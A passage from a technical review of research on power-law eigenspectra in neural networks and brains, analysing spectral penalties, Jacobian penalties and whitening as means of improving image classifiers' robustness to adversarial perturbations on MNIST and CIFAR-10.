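The sum is the total activity of the neurons, and γ sets how strongly J penalizes that activity. Slower decay increases the penalty without adding information, so J is highest exactly at the critical exponent, provided that γ is small. An artificial network has no such penalty unless its designer adds one.

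This result does not show that a rough network is safe, because it assumes random noise and a decoder built with perfect knowledge of the code. If an attacker turned the grating slightly, this decoder would output the new angle, which is correct. Trained classifiers are vulnerable because they fall well short of that ideal. The result does show that a steep code need not be fragile, contrary to what the first two premises together assume. Tatsukawa and Teramae also cite work by Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan on simple linear readouts, where non-differentiable codes could generalize better than differentiable ones if training examples were few and the task suited the code.

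The assumption that each neuron's noise is independent is a simplification. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, studied the noise in recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons from each of five mice, which saw gratings tilted between 43 and 47 degrees. They measured the variance of the noise along each of its principal components and how closely each component lined up with the change in activity that signals a change in tilt. The variances alone were not enough to work out how much information the neurons carried about the tilt; the alignment was needed too. The many small noise components contributed substantially to that information. They concluded that information in mouse visual cortex keeps growing with the number of neurons instead of levelling off at a cap like 1/σ₁², although this is an extrapolation beyond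 the neurons they recorded.

### Rough codes with the observed spectrum

Bauer, Keup and colleagues (2026) found in *Discrete signaling mediates chaotic regularization in recurrent neural networks* that a rough code can also produce a spectrum with an exponent near 1, so an exponent near 1 in the mouse does not establish that its visual code is smooth. They modelled spiking neurons as randomly connected units that are either on or off. Such networks are chaotic. If a tiny change in the input switches one unit, that unit makes others switch, and the difference spreads.

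Bauer and colleagues calculated how the similarity between two responses depends on the similarity between the two inputs. Without other noise, identical inputs produce responses with a similarity of 1. If the inputs differ even slightly, the similarity of the responses drops to 1 − Δ, where Δ depends on the strength of the connections and the time since the input arrived. It then declines gradually as the inputs become less alike. The code is therefore not differentiable anywhere, but similar images still get more similar responses than unrelated ones.

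A linear readout of the chaotic network, trained on about 4,000 small photographs, could tell cars from planes with 80% accuracy, the same as a comparable network without chaos. Near a training example with output y, the readout gives about (1 − Δ)y, where Δ is the sudden drop in similarity, so the drop shrinks the output but doesn't change its sign.

Bauer and colleagues then gave the model natural images from the 2019 mouse experiment. When the connections within the network were about as strong as those from the input, the eigenspectrum had an exponent of about 0.97. In a simplified version of the model, the rough part of the response adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, which flattens the tail. The balance between the two kinds of connections is adjustable, and the model was not fitted to the recordings in detail, so the match is no evidence that the mouse's code is rough. But the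 match does mean that the measured exponent can't rule out a rough code. The recordings cover a few hundred components, while the theorem concerns how the eigenvalues decay beyond any finite number of components.

Bauer and colleagues measured how well the network generalized but did not test it against adversarial attacks. The network's tolerance of small changes depends on those changes being unrelated to the features the readout uses, and an attacker would search for changes that do affect those features.

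## How the spectral penalties work

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a network with a 1/n spectrum resists attacks, so researchers have to test this by training such networks and attacking them. To train them, they add a spectral penalty to the usual classification loss. The penalty is calculated from a layer's eigenvalues, and it is zero when the spectrum matches a chosen power law and grows as the spectrum departs from it. Minimizing the sum trains the network on its task while pushing the spectrum toward that power law.

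### A target for each eigenvalue

For a layer with N neurons, Nassar and colleagues set up a target sequence

γₙ = κ n^(−α)

They choose κ so that the target equals the actual eigenvalue at a cut-off rank τ, which means κ = λ_τ · τ^α. The penalty adds up the departures from the target at that rank and beyond:

R = (β/N) · Σ [ (λₙ/γₙ − 1)² + max(0, λₙ/γₙ − 1) ], summed from n = τ to N

The factor β sets the strength of the penalty, and the researchers tried values of 1, 2 and 5. The formula allows a different exponent α for each layer, but they used α = 1 throughout. They set τ to 10 because the mouse spectrum followed a power law only from about the tenth component.

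If the tenth eigenvalue is 0.02, then κ is 0.2 and the target for the twentieth eigenvalue is 0.2/20 = 0.01. Suppose the twentieth eigenvalue is actually 0.015. The ratio λₙ/γₙ is then 1.5, so the squared term is 0.25 and the one-sided term is 0.5. Together they add 0.75 to the penalty before scaling by β/N. If the eigenvalue is instead 0.005, the ratio is 0.5. The squared term is still 0.25, but the one-sided term is zero, so the total before scaling is 0.25.

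The relative difference between the penalties for eigenvalues above and below the target is greatest close to the target. An eigenvalue that is 1% too large adds 0.0101 to the penalty, about a hundred times as much as one that is 1% too small. An eigenvalue that is too small never adds more than 1, while one that is ten times the target adds 90.

Nassar and colleagues added the one-sided term because slow decay makes a code discontinuous in the infinite-width theory. A conference reviewer of their paper objected that the term favours decay faster than 1/n, and asked whether faster decay might then be better. The penalty is still smallest at exactly 1/n, but when the classification loss pulls the spectrum away from that target, faster decay is penalized much less than slower decay.

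The penalty leaves the first nine eigenvalues free. A penalty of zero therefore fixes the shape of the tail but hardly restricts the participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension. For example, the penalty is zero for a layer of 1,000 neurons with a perfect 1/n tail from the tenth eigenvalue on. The layer's participation ratio is about 159 if the first nine eigenvalues all equal the tenth, but about 1.2 if the first is 500 times the tenth and the other eight equal the tenth.

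### Estimating eigenvalues during training

The eigenvalues change whenever the weights do, which is at every training step. Finding them means decomposing each layer's covariance matrix, and the time this takes grows with the cube of the layer's width. A layer twice as wide takes eight times as long. Nassar and colleagues therefore decompose the matrices only once per epoch, which is one pass through the training set:

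1. At the start of the epoch, run the full training set through the network and find the eigenvectors of each layer's covariance matrix. Store them as the columns of a matrix V and keep V frozen until the next epoch.
2. At each training step, compute the covariance matrix Σ_b of the layer's activations for the current mini-batch, the group of images used in that step.
3. Compute VᵀΣ_bV and treat its diagonal entries as the eigenvalues. The nth entry is the variance of the mini-batch along the nth frozen direction.
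4. Put these values into the formula for R, and calculate how R changes with the weights through Σ_b alone, treating V as a constant.

This works when the weights change slowly. If a covariance matrix changes slightly, each eigenvalue changes by almost exactly the change in variance along its old direction. The direction also turns, but this has a much smaller effect on the eigenvalue, one that shrinks to zero faster than the change in the matrix. The method is therefore correct in the limit as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move in each step, approaches zero.

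At larger learning rates, the frozen directions go out of date. Consider two neurons whose covariance matrix has eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2. If the frozen directions are off by 10 degrees, the estimates are about 1.75 and 0.25. The large eigenvalue is 3% too low, but the small one is 24% too high. Errors in the directions always make the spectrum look flatter, because each estimate is a weighted average of the true eigenvalues. A penalty based on these estimates would tend to push the true spectrum past 1/n toward faster decay.

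A reviewer asked for an estimate of this error. Nassar and colleagues instead tried to keep it small by using a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. The spectrum of their network with one hidden layer ended up close to 1/n, so the error probably did little harm there.

The shortcut still takes time that grows with the cube of the width, because it multiplies V, Σ_b and V together using standard matrix multiplication. But graphics processors multiply matrices much faster than they decompose them.

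### Batch size and learning rate

Nassar and colleagues write that a reasonable estimate of the eigenvalues needs a mini-batch at least as large as the widest layer, and they made theirs 1.5 times as large. One reason for such a rule is that a batch smaller than the layer forces some eigenvalues of the covariance matrix to zero. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) notes that the matrix's rank is at most the number of images or the number of neurons, whichever is smaller. With 100 images and 1,000 neurons, at least 900 eigenvalues are therefore zero, whatever the activations are.

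Larger batches still give a distorted estimate of the spectrum. Suppose 1,000 neurons vary independently, each with variance 1, so the true spectrum is flat. For a batch of 1,500 images, random matrix theory predicts that the estimated eigenvalues will range from about 0.03 to 3.3.

That argument applies to eigenvalues computed from the mini-batch's own covariance matrix. Frozen directions avoid most of the problem, because a batch's variance along a fixed direction has no systematic error at any batch size. For roughly bell-shaped activations, its typical random error is √(2/B) for B images, or 14% with 100 images. Smaller batches might therefore have been good enough, although Nassar and colleagues call the large-batch requirement unavoidable.

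Nassar and colleagues used very large batches. A reviewer who read their code found batches of 1,500 to 3,500 images for dense networks, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, and 6,000 for convolutional ones. A convolutional layer slides small filters over the image, and each filter produces an activation at every position. Nassar and colleagues combine all of these activations and regularize them as one layer. If 16 filters scan a 28-by-28 digit and a later step halves each side of the result, about 3,000 activations remain. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so batches of 6,000 allow ten training steps per epoch.

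The reviewer suspected that such batches could exceed a graphics processor's memory on CIFAR-10, whose images are larger and in colour. Networks for natural images also usually start training with a large learning rate, which would make the frozen eigenvectors go out of date sooner. Nassar and colleagues said they worked with handwritten digits partly because of the small learning rate, and that their implementation was meant for studying the question, not for general use.

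### Penalties on a fitted slope

Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues replaced the separate targets with a single one in *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*. They estimate the exponent by least squares, over a range of ranks where the spectrum is roughly straight on log-log axes:

α = − Σ (log n − m)(log λₙ − q) / Σ (log n − m)²

where m and q are the averages of log n and log λₙ over the chosen range. The penalty is then

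β · |α − α_target|

The experiments used penalty strengths of 0.1 and 1.0, and targets from 0.6 to 5. The training settings were close to those used in 2020, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and batches of 2,500 for a layer of 2,000 neurons.

The table compares the two penalties for a layer of 1,000 neurons whose spectrum is an exact power law from the tenth component on. The target exponent and β are both 1 for both penalties.

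| Actual exponent | Penalty with a target for each eigenvalue | Penalty on the fitted slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,290 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.27 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 1.0 |

For comparison, a classifier that gives all ten digits equal probability has a classification loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. The 2020 penalty would therefore dominate training at an exponent of 0.5, but at an exponent of 2 it is smaller than this loss. The slope penalty treats errors above and below the target exponent equally, which makes it better suited to comparing many targets, as Gerum and colleagues later did.

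The slope penalty also constrains the spectrum less than the 2020 penalty. In a fit through just three eigenvalues, at ranks 10, 100 and 1,000, the slope depends only on the first and last, because the ranks are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis. If those two eigenvalues are 0.02 and 0.0002, the fitted exponent is exactly 1, and the middle eigenvalue can be anywhere between them. Under the 2020 penalty, the middle eigenvalue's target would be 0.002, and a value of 0.02 would give a penalty of 90. With hundreds of eigenvalues, the slope penalty still constrains only one weighted sum of their logarithms, so a spectrum with a bend can have the same fitted exponent as a straight one.

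In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) adapted the slope penalty to ResNet-50, a much larger network, which they trained on photographs without labels. They wanted to make its activations easier to predict from recordings of monkey visual cortex, and did not test it against adversarial attacks.

Their version doesn't need the full covariance matrix. They subtract the mean of each column from the table of activations and extract only its 40 largest singular values, S₁ to S₄₀. The square of each singular value is proportional to the variance along one principal component, so they calculate

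λᵢ = Sᵢ² / (S₁² + S₂² + …)

and fit the exponent over components 5 to 15, where the spectrum was approximately straight. The penalty is again the strength times |α − α_target|. They applied it to one layer near the end of the network, and only after the first 10 of 200 epochs, to make training more stable.

Extracting 40 components takes far less computation than a full decomposition, and the batch no longer has to be larger than the layer. But the penalty now depends on only eleven eigenvalues, the fifth through the fifteenth. At an exponent of 1, the largest of these is just three times the smallest. In a 1/n spectrum with 1,000 components, 56% of the variance lies beyond the fifteenth, which this penalty does not directly control. The 2020 penalty acts from the tenth component on, so the two overlap only at ranks 10 to 15. Training a network to an exponent of 1 can therefore constrain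 quite different parts of the spectrum, depending on the penalty.

Neither slope penalty guarantees that the network reaches its target. Kostousov and colleagues found that networks trained with a weak penalty did not always reach it, so they grouped their results by measured exponent. They also caution that networks with similar exponents may differ in other ways, and that the penalty may change more than the exponent.

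### Scale and sensitivity

None of the three penalties depends on the overall scale of the activations. If every activation in a layer becomes c times as large, every eigenvalue becomes c² times as large. In the 2020 penalty, κ is proportional to the tenth eigenvalue, so the targets also grow by c² and the ratios λₙ/γₙ stay the same. In the slope penalty, every log λₙ rises by 2 log c, which shifts the line without changing its slope. Kostousov and colleagues divide by the sum of the eigenvalues, which cancels the factor of c² before they fit the line.

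The layer's slopes grow by a factor of c, so none of the three penalties puts an upper limit on the network's sensitivity to its input.

How easily a classifier can be fooled depends on how fast its final scores change with the image, relative to the gaps between them. A larger scale doesn't by itself make it easier to fool. If all ten scores become ten times as large, the highest is still the highest, and an attacker needs the same change to the image as before. The eigenspectrum doesn't determine this relative rate, because it measures only how activations vary over the images in the data.

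In the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, for example, some pixels near the corners are blank in every training image. The weights on those pixels contribute nothing to the variance of the activations, so their size doesn't affect the eigenspectrum. They don't affect the classification loss on the training images either, so training leaves them at their random initial values unless another loss term shrinks them. An attacker can still brighten those pixels by ε, and the network will respond in proportion to the weights.

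The Jacobian penalty that Nassar and colleagues used for comparison does act on such weights. For a batch of B images, it is

(0.01/B) · Σ ‖∇ₓL‖²

where the sum runs over the images. The gradient ∇ₓL has an entry for every pixel, including the blank ones, and it generally changes when the weights grow. Ordinary weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights, also shrinks them. So does the penalty that Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, put on the largest singular value of each hidden layer's weight matrix. Doubling the weights doubles that value but leaves the exponent of a ReLU layer's eigenspectrum unchanged if the biases double too.

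Holzhausen, Merlid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Biologically Inspired Mechanisms of Adversarial Robustness*, compared how these penalties affect a layer's slopes. They trained networks with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10, using the 2020 penalty with batches of 1,000 images, and mapped the size of the hidden layer's Jacobian on a random plane through one test photograph. The slopes were steepest in the unregularized network and gentlest with weight decay or a Jacobian penalty. With the spectral penalty, they were in between and changed abruptly from place to place. A map around one photograph is limited evidence, but it agrees with the algebra, in which the spectral penalty can lower the slopes as a side effect while the other two penalties act on them more directly.

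Holzhausen and colleagues also found that the regularized layer's spectrum followed a power law well on CIFAR-10 images, although the exponent was further from 1 than they expected. When they fed the layer random noise instead, the spectrum was completely flat.

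## The 2020 experiments on handwritten digits

Nassar and colleagues tested their penalty on MNIST, partly because the dataset suits the low learning rate that the frozen eigenvectors require. Networks can also learn these digits without added techniques such as dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Without such techniques, it is easier to attribute a change in robustness to the penalty.

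Every result comes from three training runs with different random seeds. Nassar and colleagues attacked the networks with FGSM and 40-step PGD and plotted accuracy against ε. They published curves without tables, so the ranking of the networks is clearer than the size of the differences between them.

Nassar and colleagues tried three penalty strengths β and showed the best in the main text and all three in an appendix. A reviewer asked what "best" meant, and the published paper does not define it. If it means the highest robust accuracy, the choice slightly favours the penalty, because the regularized result is picked from three and the unregularized network has only one. Even if β made no difference, picking the best of three averages would overstate accuracy by about half the standard deviation of a single run. That is too small to explain the improvement, which the same reviewer judged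 considerable.

Another reviewer noticed that changing β hardly changed the spectrum. The experiments therefore compare only unregularized networks with networks pushed close to 1/n, and can't show how robustness varies with the exponent.

### One hidden layer

The simplest network had one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons, each applying a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any input to a value between 0 and 1. With the penalty, the layer's spectrum followed 1/n closely, and the network was clearly more robust to both FGSM and PGD than the unregularized one. Nassar and colleagues acknowledge that it was far less robust than the best defences, but stress that it had never trained on an adversarial image.

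These networks used batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's signal to a standard mean and variance over the mini-batch. It helped the regularized network reach a 1/n eigenspectrum sooner and made the penalty more effective. It did not affect the unregularized network's robustness, so batch normalization alone can't explain the difference in robustness between the two networks.

The unregularized network may have been a weak baseline. A reviewer suspected that batch normalization did no harm only because the learning rate was so low, and suggested comparing the spectral penalty with a network trained at a higher initial rate, perhaps with a penalty on its weights. Without such a comparison, it is hard to know how much of the gain any method that restrains the weights would also produce.

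### A flatter spectrum

The smoothness argument would lead one to expect that the unregularized spectrum decayed too slowly and that the penalty made it steeper. The opposite probably happened. Nassar and colleagues write that the regularized network has a "much higher effective dimension", and their plot of the two spectra marks the component at which each reaches 90% of the variance. For a layer of 2,000 neurons with an exact power law, this count depends on the exponent as follows:

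| Exponent α | Components needed for 90% of the variance |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,626 |
| 1 | 883 |
| 1.5 | 44 |
| 2 | 6 |

The count rose, so the unregularized spectrum most likely decayed faster than 1/n, and the penalty flattened it. If the spectrum had decayed more slowly, pushing it to 1/n would have lowered the count.

The penalty leaves the first nine eigenvalues free, so the unregularized network could reach 90% of the variance early even with a slowly decaying tail, if a few leading components held nearly all the variance. But two other considerations also point to a steep tail.

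The first is the size of the images, which have 784 pixels each. The weighted sums that feed the 2,000 neurons can therefore vary in at most 784 directions, and any variance beyond the 784th component has to come from the curvature of the sigmoid. An exact 1/n spectrum would have about 11% of its variance in those later components, and ordinary training doesn't require that much.

In deeper networks, the penalty brought the last hidden layer's eigenspectrum to 1/n but moved the earlier layers only part of the way. Nassar and colleagues proposed giving each layer its own target exponent, decreasing with depth to 1 at the last layer, which suggests that the earlier layers had exponents above 1.

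If the unregularized spectrum decayed faster than 1/n, the penalty's one-sided term, which discourages slow decay, was zero for most eigenvalues. The penalty then acted mainly through the squared term, which raised small eigenvalues.

The smoothness argument doesn't predict that regularization would help. It implies that the unregularized network, whose eigenspectrum decayed faster, should have been at least as robust as the regularized one. The loss of detail that very fast decay is supposed to cause could explain lower accuracy on ordinary digits, but not weaker resistance to attacks.

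Something else must account for the gain. The penalty may have reduced the network's slopes as a side effect. It did so for Holzhausen and colleagues on CIFAR-10, but robustness did not improve there. The penalty may also have made the gradients less useful to FGSM and PGD, in which case part of the gain would not be real.

A later experiment, reported in *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*, makes the result harder to explain. Gerum and colleagues trained a similar MNIST network, also with one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons, and found that robustness rose as the spectrum became steeper. When a weak penalty gave the network the same exponent as an unregularized one, the two were equally robust. These findings suggest that flattening a steep spectrum to 1/n should have made the 2020 network less robust. The two groups used different penalties,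 and Gerum and colleagues used tanh neurons, whose activations range from −1 to 1. But if the exponent itself determined robustness, these differences should not reverse the effect.

Whether the penalty makes a spectrum steeper or flatter also depends on the images and the network. Kong and colleagues found that ordinary networks for classifying photographs have spectra that decay more slowly than 1/n. The penalty would have to make those spectra steeper, so its success on MNIST is a poor guide to how it would affect those networks.

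### Penalizing one layer or all of them

Nassar and colleagues then trained two kinds of deeper network. The dense one had three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each. The convolutional one had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, followed by a dense layer of 1,000 neurons. Each convolutional layer was followed by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small patch. None of these networks used batch normalization, dropout or weight decay.

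Nassar and colleagues applied the spectral penalty to either the last hidden layer alone or all the hidden layers, to test whether only the last one needs a 1/n spectrum, as the theorem seems to imply. They also whitened the second hidden layer of some networks, which flattens its spectrum, and trained others with a Jacobian penalty.

| Network | Change | Robustness compared with the unregularized network |
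|---|---|---|
| Dense | Spectral penalty on the last hidden layer | No better |
| Dense | Spectral penalty on all hidden layers | Better |
| Dense | Second layer whitened | Worse |
| Dense | Second layer whitened, spectral penalty on the last | Worse, with no gain from the penalty |
| Dense | Jacobian penalty | Best |
| Convolutional | Spectral penalty on the last hidden layer | Better |
| Convolutional | Spectral penalty on all hidden layers | Better, by about as much |
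| Convolutional | Jacobian penalty | Best |

In the dense network, a 1/n spectrum in the last hidden layer was not enough for robustness. Nassar and colleagues concluded that the intermediate layers matter too, and the gain from penalizing all three hidden layers supports this. But both dense networks with a spectral penalty had a nearly 1/n spectrum in the last hidden layer. They differed in the first two, where the penalty had not produced a 1/n spectrum. The improvement must therefore have come from a partial shift in those layers' spectra or from some other effect of the penalty on their weights, so it is not evidence that 1/n is the right spectrum for those layers.

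The convolutional network gained about as much from a penalty on the last layer as from a penalty on every layer, possibly because penalizing its early layers can change far fewer weights. The shared filters in its two convolutional layers have 4,752 weights in total, not counting biases, while the first two layers of the dense network have nearly 1.8 million.

Nassar and colleagues also calculated how fast each eigenvalue of the last hidden layer changes with each pixel, to see which pixels the spectrum depends on. They drew the results as images, which they call sensitivity maps. With a spectral penalty on every layer, the maps showed smooth features that spread across the digit, and the Jacobian penalty had a similar effect. They took such maps as a sign that a network had learned more relevant features.

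The maps are not a reliable sign of robustness, though. Penalizing only the last layer of the dense network also improved its maps but left it as easy to fool as before. So the better maps of the network with one hidden layer are weak evidence that better features made it robust.

### Whitening the middle layer

For the whitening test, Nassar and colleagues inserted an extra step after the second hidden layer. It takes the layer's activations x, subtracts their mean μ and multiplies by the inverse of a matrix R:

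x̃ = R⁻¹(x − μ), where RRᵀ = Σ

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of x, computed from each mini-batch during training. The covariance of x̃ is R⁻¹ΣR⁻ᵀ, which is the identity matrix, so all its eigenvalues are 1. This flat spectrum is the worst case in the infinite-width theory.

The whitened dense network was more fragile than the unregularized one, and its sensitivity maps lost their structure. Adding the spectral penalty to the last hidden layer gave that layer a 1/n tail but didn't make the network more robust. Nassar and colleagues argue that whitening makes the second layer's code non-differentiable in the infinite-width theory, and that a later layer can't fix this.

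Whitening makes some attacks easier. If the activations have a variance of 1 along one direction and 0.0001 along another, whitening divides them by their standard deviations, 1 and 0.01. An attacker who can move the activations by 0.01 along the second direction then causes a change of 1 after whitening, which is as large as the typical difference between two digits along that direction. Whitening can therefore give directions that hardly mattered before a strong influence on the network's answer.

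But a flat spectrum in the middle layer does not make a network fragile by itself. The third layer starts by multiplying its input by a weight matrix W and adding a bias b. Take any ordinary dense network, insert the whitening step, and replace W with WR and b with b + Wμ. The third layer then receives

WR · R⁻¹(x − μ) + b + Wμ = Wx + b

which is exactly what it received before. As long as μ and R stay fixed during testing, the new network gives the same answer to every image, attacked or not, although its second layer now has a perfectly flat spectrum. Every robust dense network with an invertible covariance matrix in its second layer therefore has an equally robust counterpart with a flat one.

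The whitened networks were fragile because training produced different weights for them. Training starts from random weights, which give all the whitened directions roughly equal influence. A robust network would need the weak directions to have less influence, but minimizing the classification loss on clean digits does little to reduce it. The experiment shows that whitening is a bad way to train a robust network and that a 1/n last layer doesn't compensate for it, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the spectrum.

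Nassar and colleagues suggest that their results may help explain earlier reports that batch normalization makes deep networks less robust. Batch normalization gives each neuron the same variance, as whitening does, but whitening also removes the correlations between neurons. In their own network with one hidden layer, batch normalization did not reduce robustness, so the link remains a conjecture.

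### Comparison with a Jacobian penalty

The Jacobian penalty made both deeper networks more robust than the spectral penalty did. One reviewer of the paper by Nassar and colleagues wrote that the spectral penalty was much less effective, and that as the attacks grew stronger, networks with it failed while those with the Jacobian penalty still resisted. Another reviewer wanted confirmation that the accuracy of the networks with the Jacobian penalty would eventually fall to zero, as it should when an attack works properly.

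If anything, the comparison favored the spectral penalty, because Nassar and colleagues tried three strengths of it and showed the best, but took the strength of the Jacobian penalty, 0.01, from another group's earlier work. They compared against the Jacobian penalty because it is one of the few methods that need neither adversarial examples nor changes to the inputs or the network.

The Jacobian penalty has a direct connection to the attacks. To a first approximation, FGSM raises the loss by

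ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g₇₈₄|)

where gⱼ is the gradient of the loss with respect to pixel j. This sum is at most 28 times the Euclidean length of the gradient, since 28 is the square root of 784. The Jacobian penalty shrinks the square of that length, so it limits how much damage a small step can do at the training images. The spectral penalty sets no such limit.

The networks with the Jacobian penalty did not have 1/n spectra. One reviewer read the plots as showing a significantly faster decay. This faster decay fits the smoothness argument better than the result for one hidden layer does, because the most robust networks had the steeper spectra. The results also mean that a network can be robust without a 1/n spectrum, as Nassar and colleagues concluded.

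### White noise

Nassar and colleagues also tested the networks on digits with white noise, which adds an independent random change to each pixel. Here the spectral penalty came closer to matching the Jacobian penalty in the dense network and outperformed it in the convolutional network.

The two kinds of test can rank networks differently because noise must be much larger than an attack to cause errors, so it moves the image much further from where it started. The Jacobian penalty controls the slope only at the training images, and slopes further away may be quite different. The spectral penalty depends on how activations vary over whole batches of digits. This might explain why networks trained with it hold up better against large random changes, although Nassar and colleagues did not test this.

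The result could matter for images that are blurred or noisy but not deliberately altered to fool the network. It doesn't make up for the weaker performance under attack, which the experiments were meant to improve.

### Peer review

The paper by Nassar and colleagues appeared at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. The chair who wrote the meta-review judged it borderline but just good enough to accept. The main complaint was that every experiment used MNIST. The chair and several reviewers wanted tests on natural images, because such images have a different spectrum from handwritten digits and because the mouse experiments had used photographs.

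The researchers replied that they had chosen MNIST to isolate the effect of the spectrum. They described the penalty as a pedagogical tool for studying neural codes and said they were not trying to design a practical training method or match the best defences. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the networks were not very robust, but it doesn't address the complaint about natural images, since an effect that appears only on simple digits would also be of limited interest to neuroscience.

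They also argued that the choice of images should make little difference to the target, because the stimulus dimension d is much larger than 1 for both digits and photographs, which puts the critical exponent near 1. But d can be much larger than 1 and still leave the exponent well above 1. The exponent is 1.2 at d = 10 and doesn't fall to 1.05 until d = 40. If handwritten digits vary in only about ten ways, a 1/n spectrum decays more slowly than a smooth code allows, and the penalty was pushing the networks toward the kind of non-smooth code it was meant to prevent.

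The chair was not convinced that natural images would have taken too much computing time, and suggested smaller versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The chair also wanted evidence on how the batch size and the frozen eigenvectors affected the results. None of this was a condition of acceptance. The published paper includes the tests with white noise but has no experiments on photographs.

One reviewer of the paper by Nassar and colleagues praised its clear methods but considered the results partly negative, because a 1/n spectrum seemed neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness. The networks with the Jacobian penalty support the view that it isn't necessary, since they were robust without one. Evidence that it isn't sufficient comes from the dense network with a penalty only on its last layer, which had a 1/n spectrum in that layer but was no more robust than before.

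The published paper states that a 1/n spectrum is not necessary for robustness, but also that networks with one are robust. That can't be true of networks with the spectrum only in the last layer. It might be true of networks with the spectrum in every hidden layer, but the only such network in the experiments had a single hidden layer, since the penalty never fully reached the early layers of the deeper networks.

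Another reviewer asked what would happen with a target steeper than 1/n, given that the Jacobian penalty produced steeper spectra and more robust networks. Nassar and colleagues had set the exponent to 1 in every experiment, so they had no results for steeper targets.

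## Whether an exponent of one is the best target

Two years after the 2020 experiments, Gerum and colleagues tried other target exponents in *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*. They built networks like those of 2020 and used their slope penalty, at a weak (β = 0.1) and a strong (β = 1.0) setting, to push the activations toward exponents from 0.6 to 5. For most of the networks, robustness peaked at exponents well above 1.

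### A sweep over target exponents

The dense networks had the same layer sizes as in 2020, either one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons or three of 1,000. The convolutional network had the same two layers of filters, but not the dense layer of 1,000 neurons that followed them in 2020. Gerum and colleagues trained it separately on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They left out dense networks for CIFAR-10 because the networks' accuracy was too low.

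They attacked every network with FGSM and 40-step PGD, and chose ε for each one so that its accuracy fell to about half the normal value. Robustness is therefore comparable between exponents within a row of this table, but not between rows:

| Network | Images | ε | Best exponent for clean accuracy | Best exponent for robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, one hidden layer | MNIST | 0.05 | about 3 | the higher the better |
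| Dense, three hidden layers | MNIST | 0.05 | about 2.4 to 3 | about 2 |
| Convolutional | MNIST | 0.1 | lower exponents, but no gain over the unregularized network | no clear peak |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | below 1 | about 3, with a broad peak |

The sentence that reports the accuracy in the last row gives the dataset as MNIST, evidently by mistake, since the abstract and the figure caption give the same result for CIFAR-10. The abstract also reports that low exponents made the convolutional network most robust on MNIST, but the results section describes no pronounced maximum, and the strong penalty helped that network only against PGD. The results for that network are therefore weak evidence for a target near 1.

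In the network with one hidden layer, clean accuracy stayed between 93% and 95% whatever the target exponent, so robustness could be increased with little loss of accuracy. A weak penalty with a target above 1.5 even raised accuracy slightly, while a strong penalty never did. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and robustness conflicted. Accuracy was highest with a weak penalty and exponents below 1, while robustness was highest with a strong penalty and exponents near 3.

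When Gerum and colleagues plotted robustness against the exponent each network actually reached, dense networks trained with the strong penalty were generally more robust than those trained with the weak one. If the exponent alone determined robustness, the penalty's strength would make no difference between networks with the same exponent, so the penalty probably changes something else as well.

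### Why the best exponent might differ from the brain's

The sweep supports the claim that a spectral penalty can make a small network more robust. But it undermines the claim that the penalty works because it copies the brain, since exponents further from the mouse's usually improved robustness more. One could still defend 1/n as a compromise between accuracy and robustness, at least on CIFAR-10, where accuracy stayed good only up to an exponent of about 1 and robustness improved above that.

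Gerum and colleagues suggest that a brain needs many dimensions because it handles many kinds of images and tasks, while their networks handled only one kind of image and one task. A network that only classifies ten kinds of object can do so with a few features, since nine directions are enough to place ten classes at equal distances from one another. Variance beyond the first nine components may therefore be of little use to the network, and a steep spectrum removes it.

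Some evidence for this explanation comes from *Why all roads don't lead to Rome*. Its experiments started with a ResNet-18, a standard network for photographs, that had learned general features from unlabelled images. Its spectrum closely followed a power law. Further training to classify images improved the network's accuracy by at least 5%, but a power law no longer fitted the spectrum well. The same happened when the further training used CIFAR-10. According to the paper, a network that learns one task keeps substantial variance along the directions the task needs and suppresses the others, which produces a sharp drop in the spectrum. The experiments didn't include adversarial attacks, and the paper calls for further work to establish that the task causes the change.

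CIFAR-10 also has ten classes, but accuracy on it was higher with low exponents, so the number of classes can't be the whole explanation. Photographs may need many more intermediate features than digits do, even when both are sorted into ten classes.

The energy cost in Tatsukawa and Teramae's calculations doesn't explain the difference. Ordinary training has no such cost, but without it the best exponents in their model are at or below the critical value, and the exponents that did best in the sweep were steeper.

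Gerum and colleagues caution that their networks were small, lacked the feedback connections of a brain, and only classified images. They think the best exponent may be different for larger networks, and might be much less than 1 for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

### The target that the theory implies

The smoothness theorem's threshold is 1 + 2/d. Nassar and colleagues rounded this to 1 without an estimate of d for MNIST. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated d for MNIST from the distances between images.

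If points fill a space of d dimensions evenly, the number of neighbours within distance r of a point grows as r^d. Going from the second-nearest neighbour to the twentieth then means going about 3.2 times as far in two dimensions, but only 1.26 times as far in ten. For each image x, let Tⱼ(x) be the distance to its jth nearest neighbour. The estimate is

d ≈ 1 / [ average over x and j of log(Tₖ(x)/Tⱼ(x)) ]

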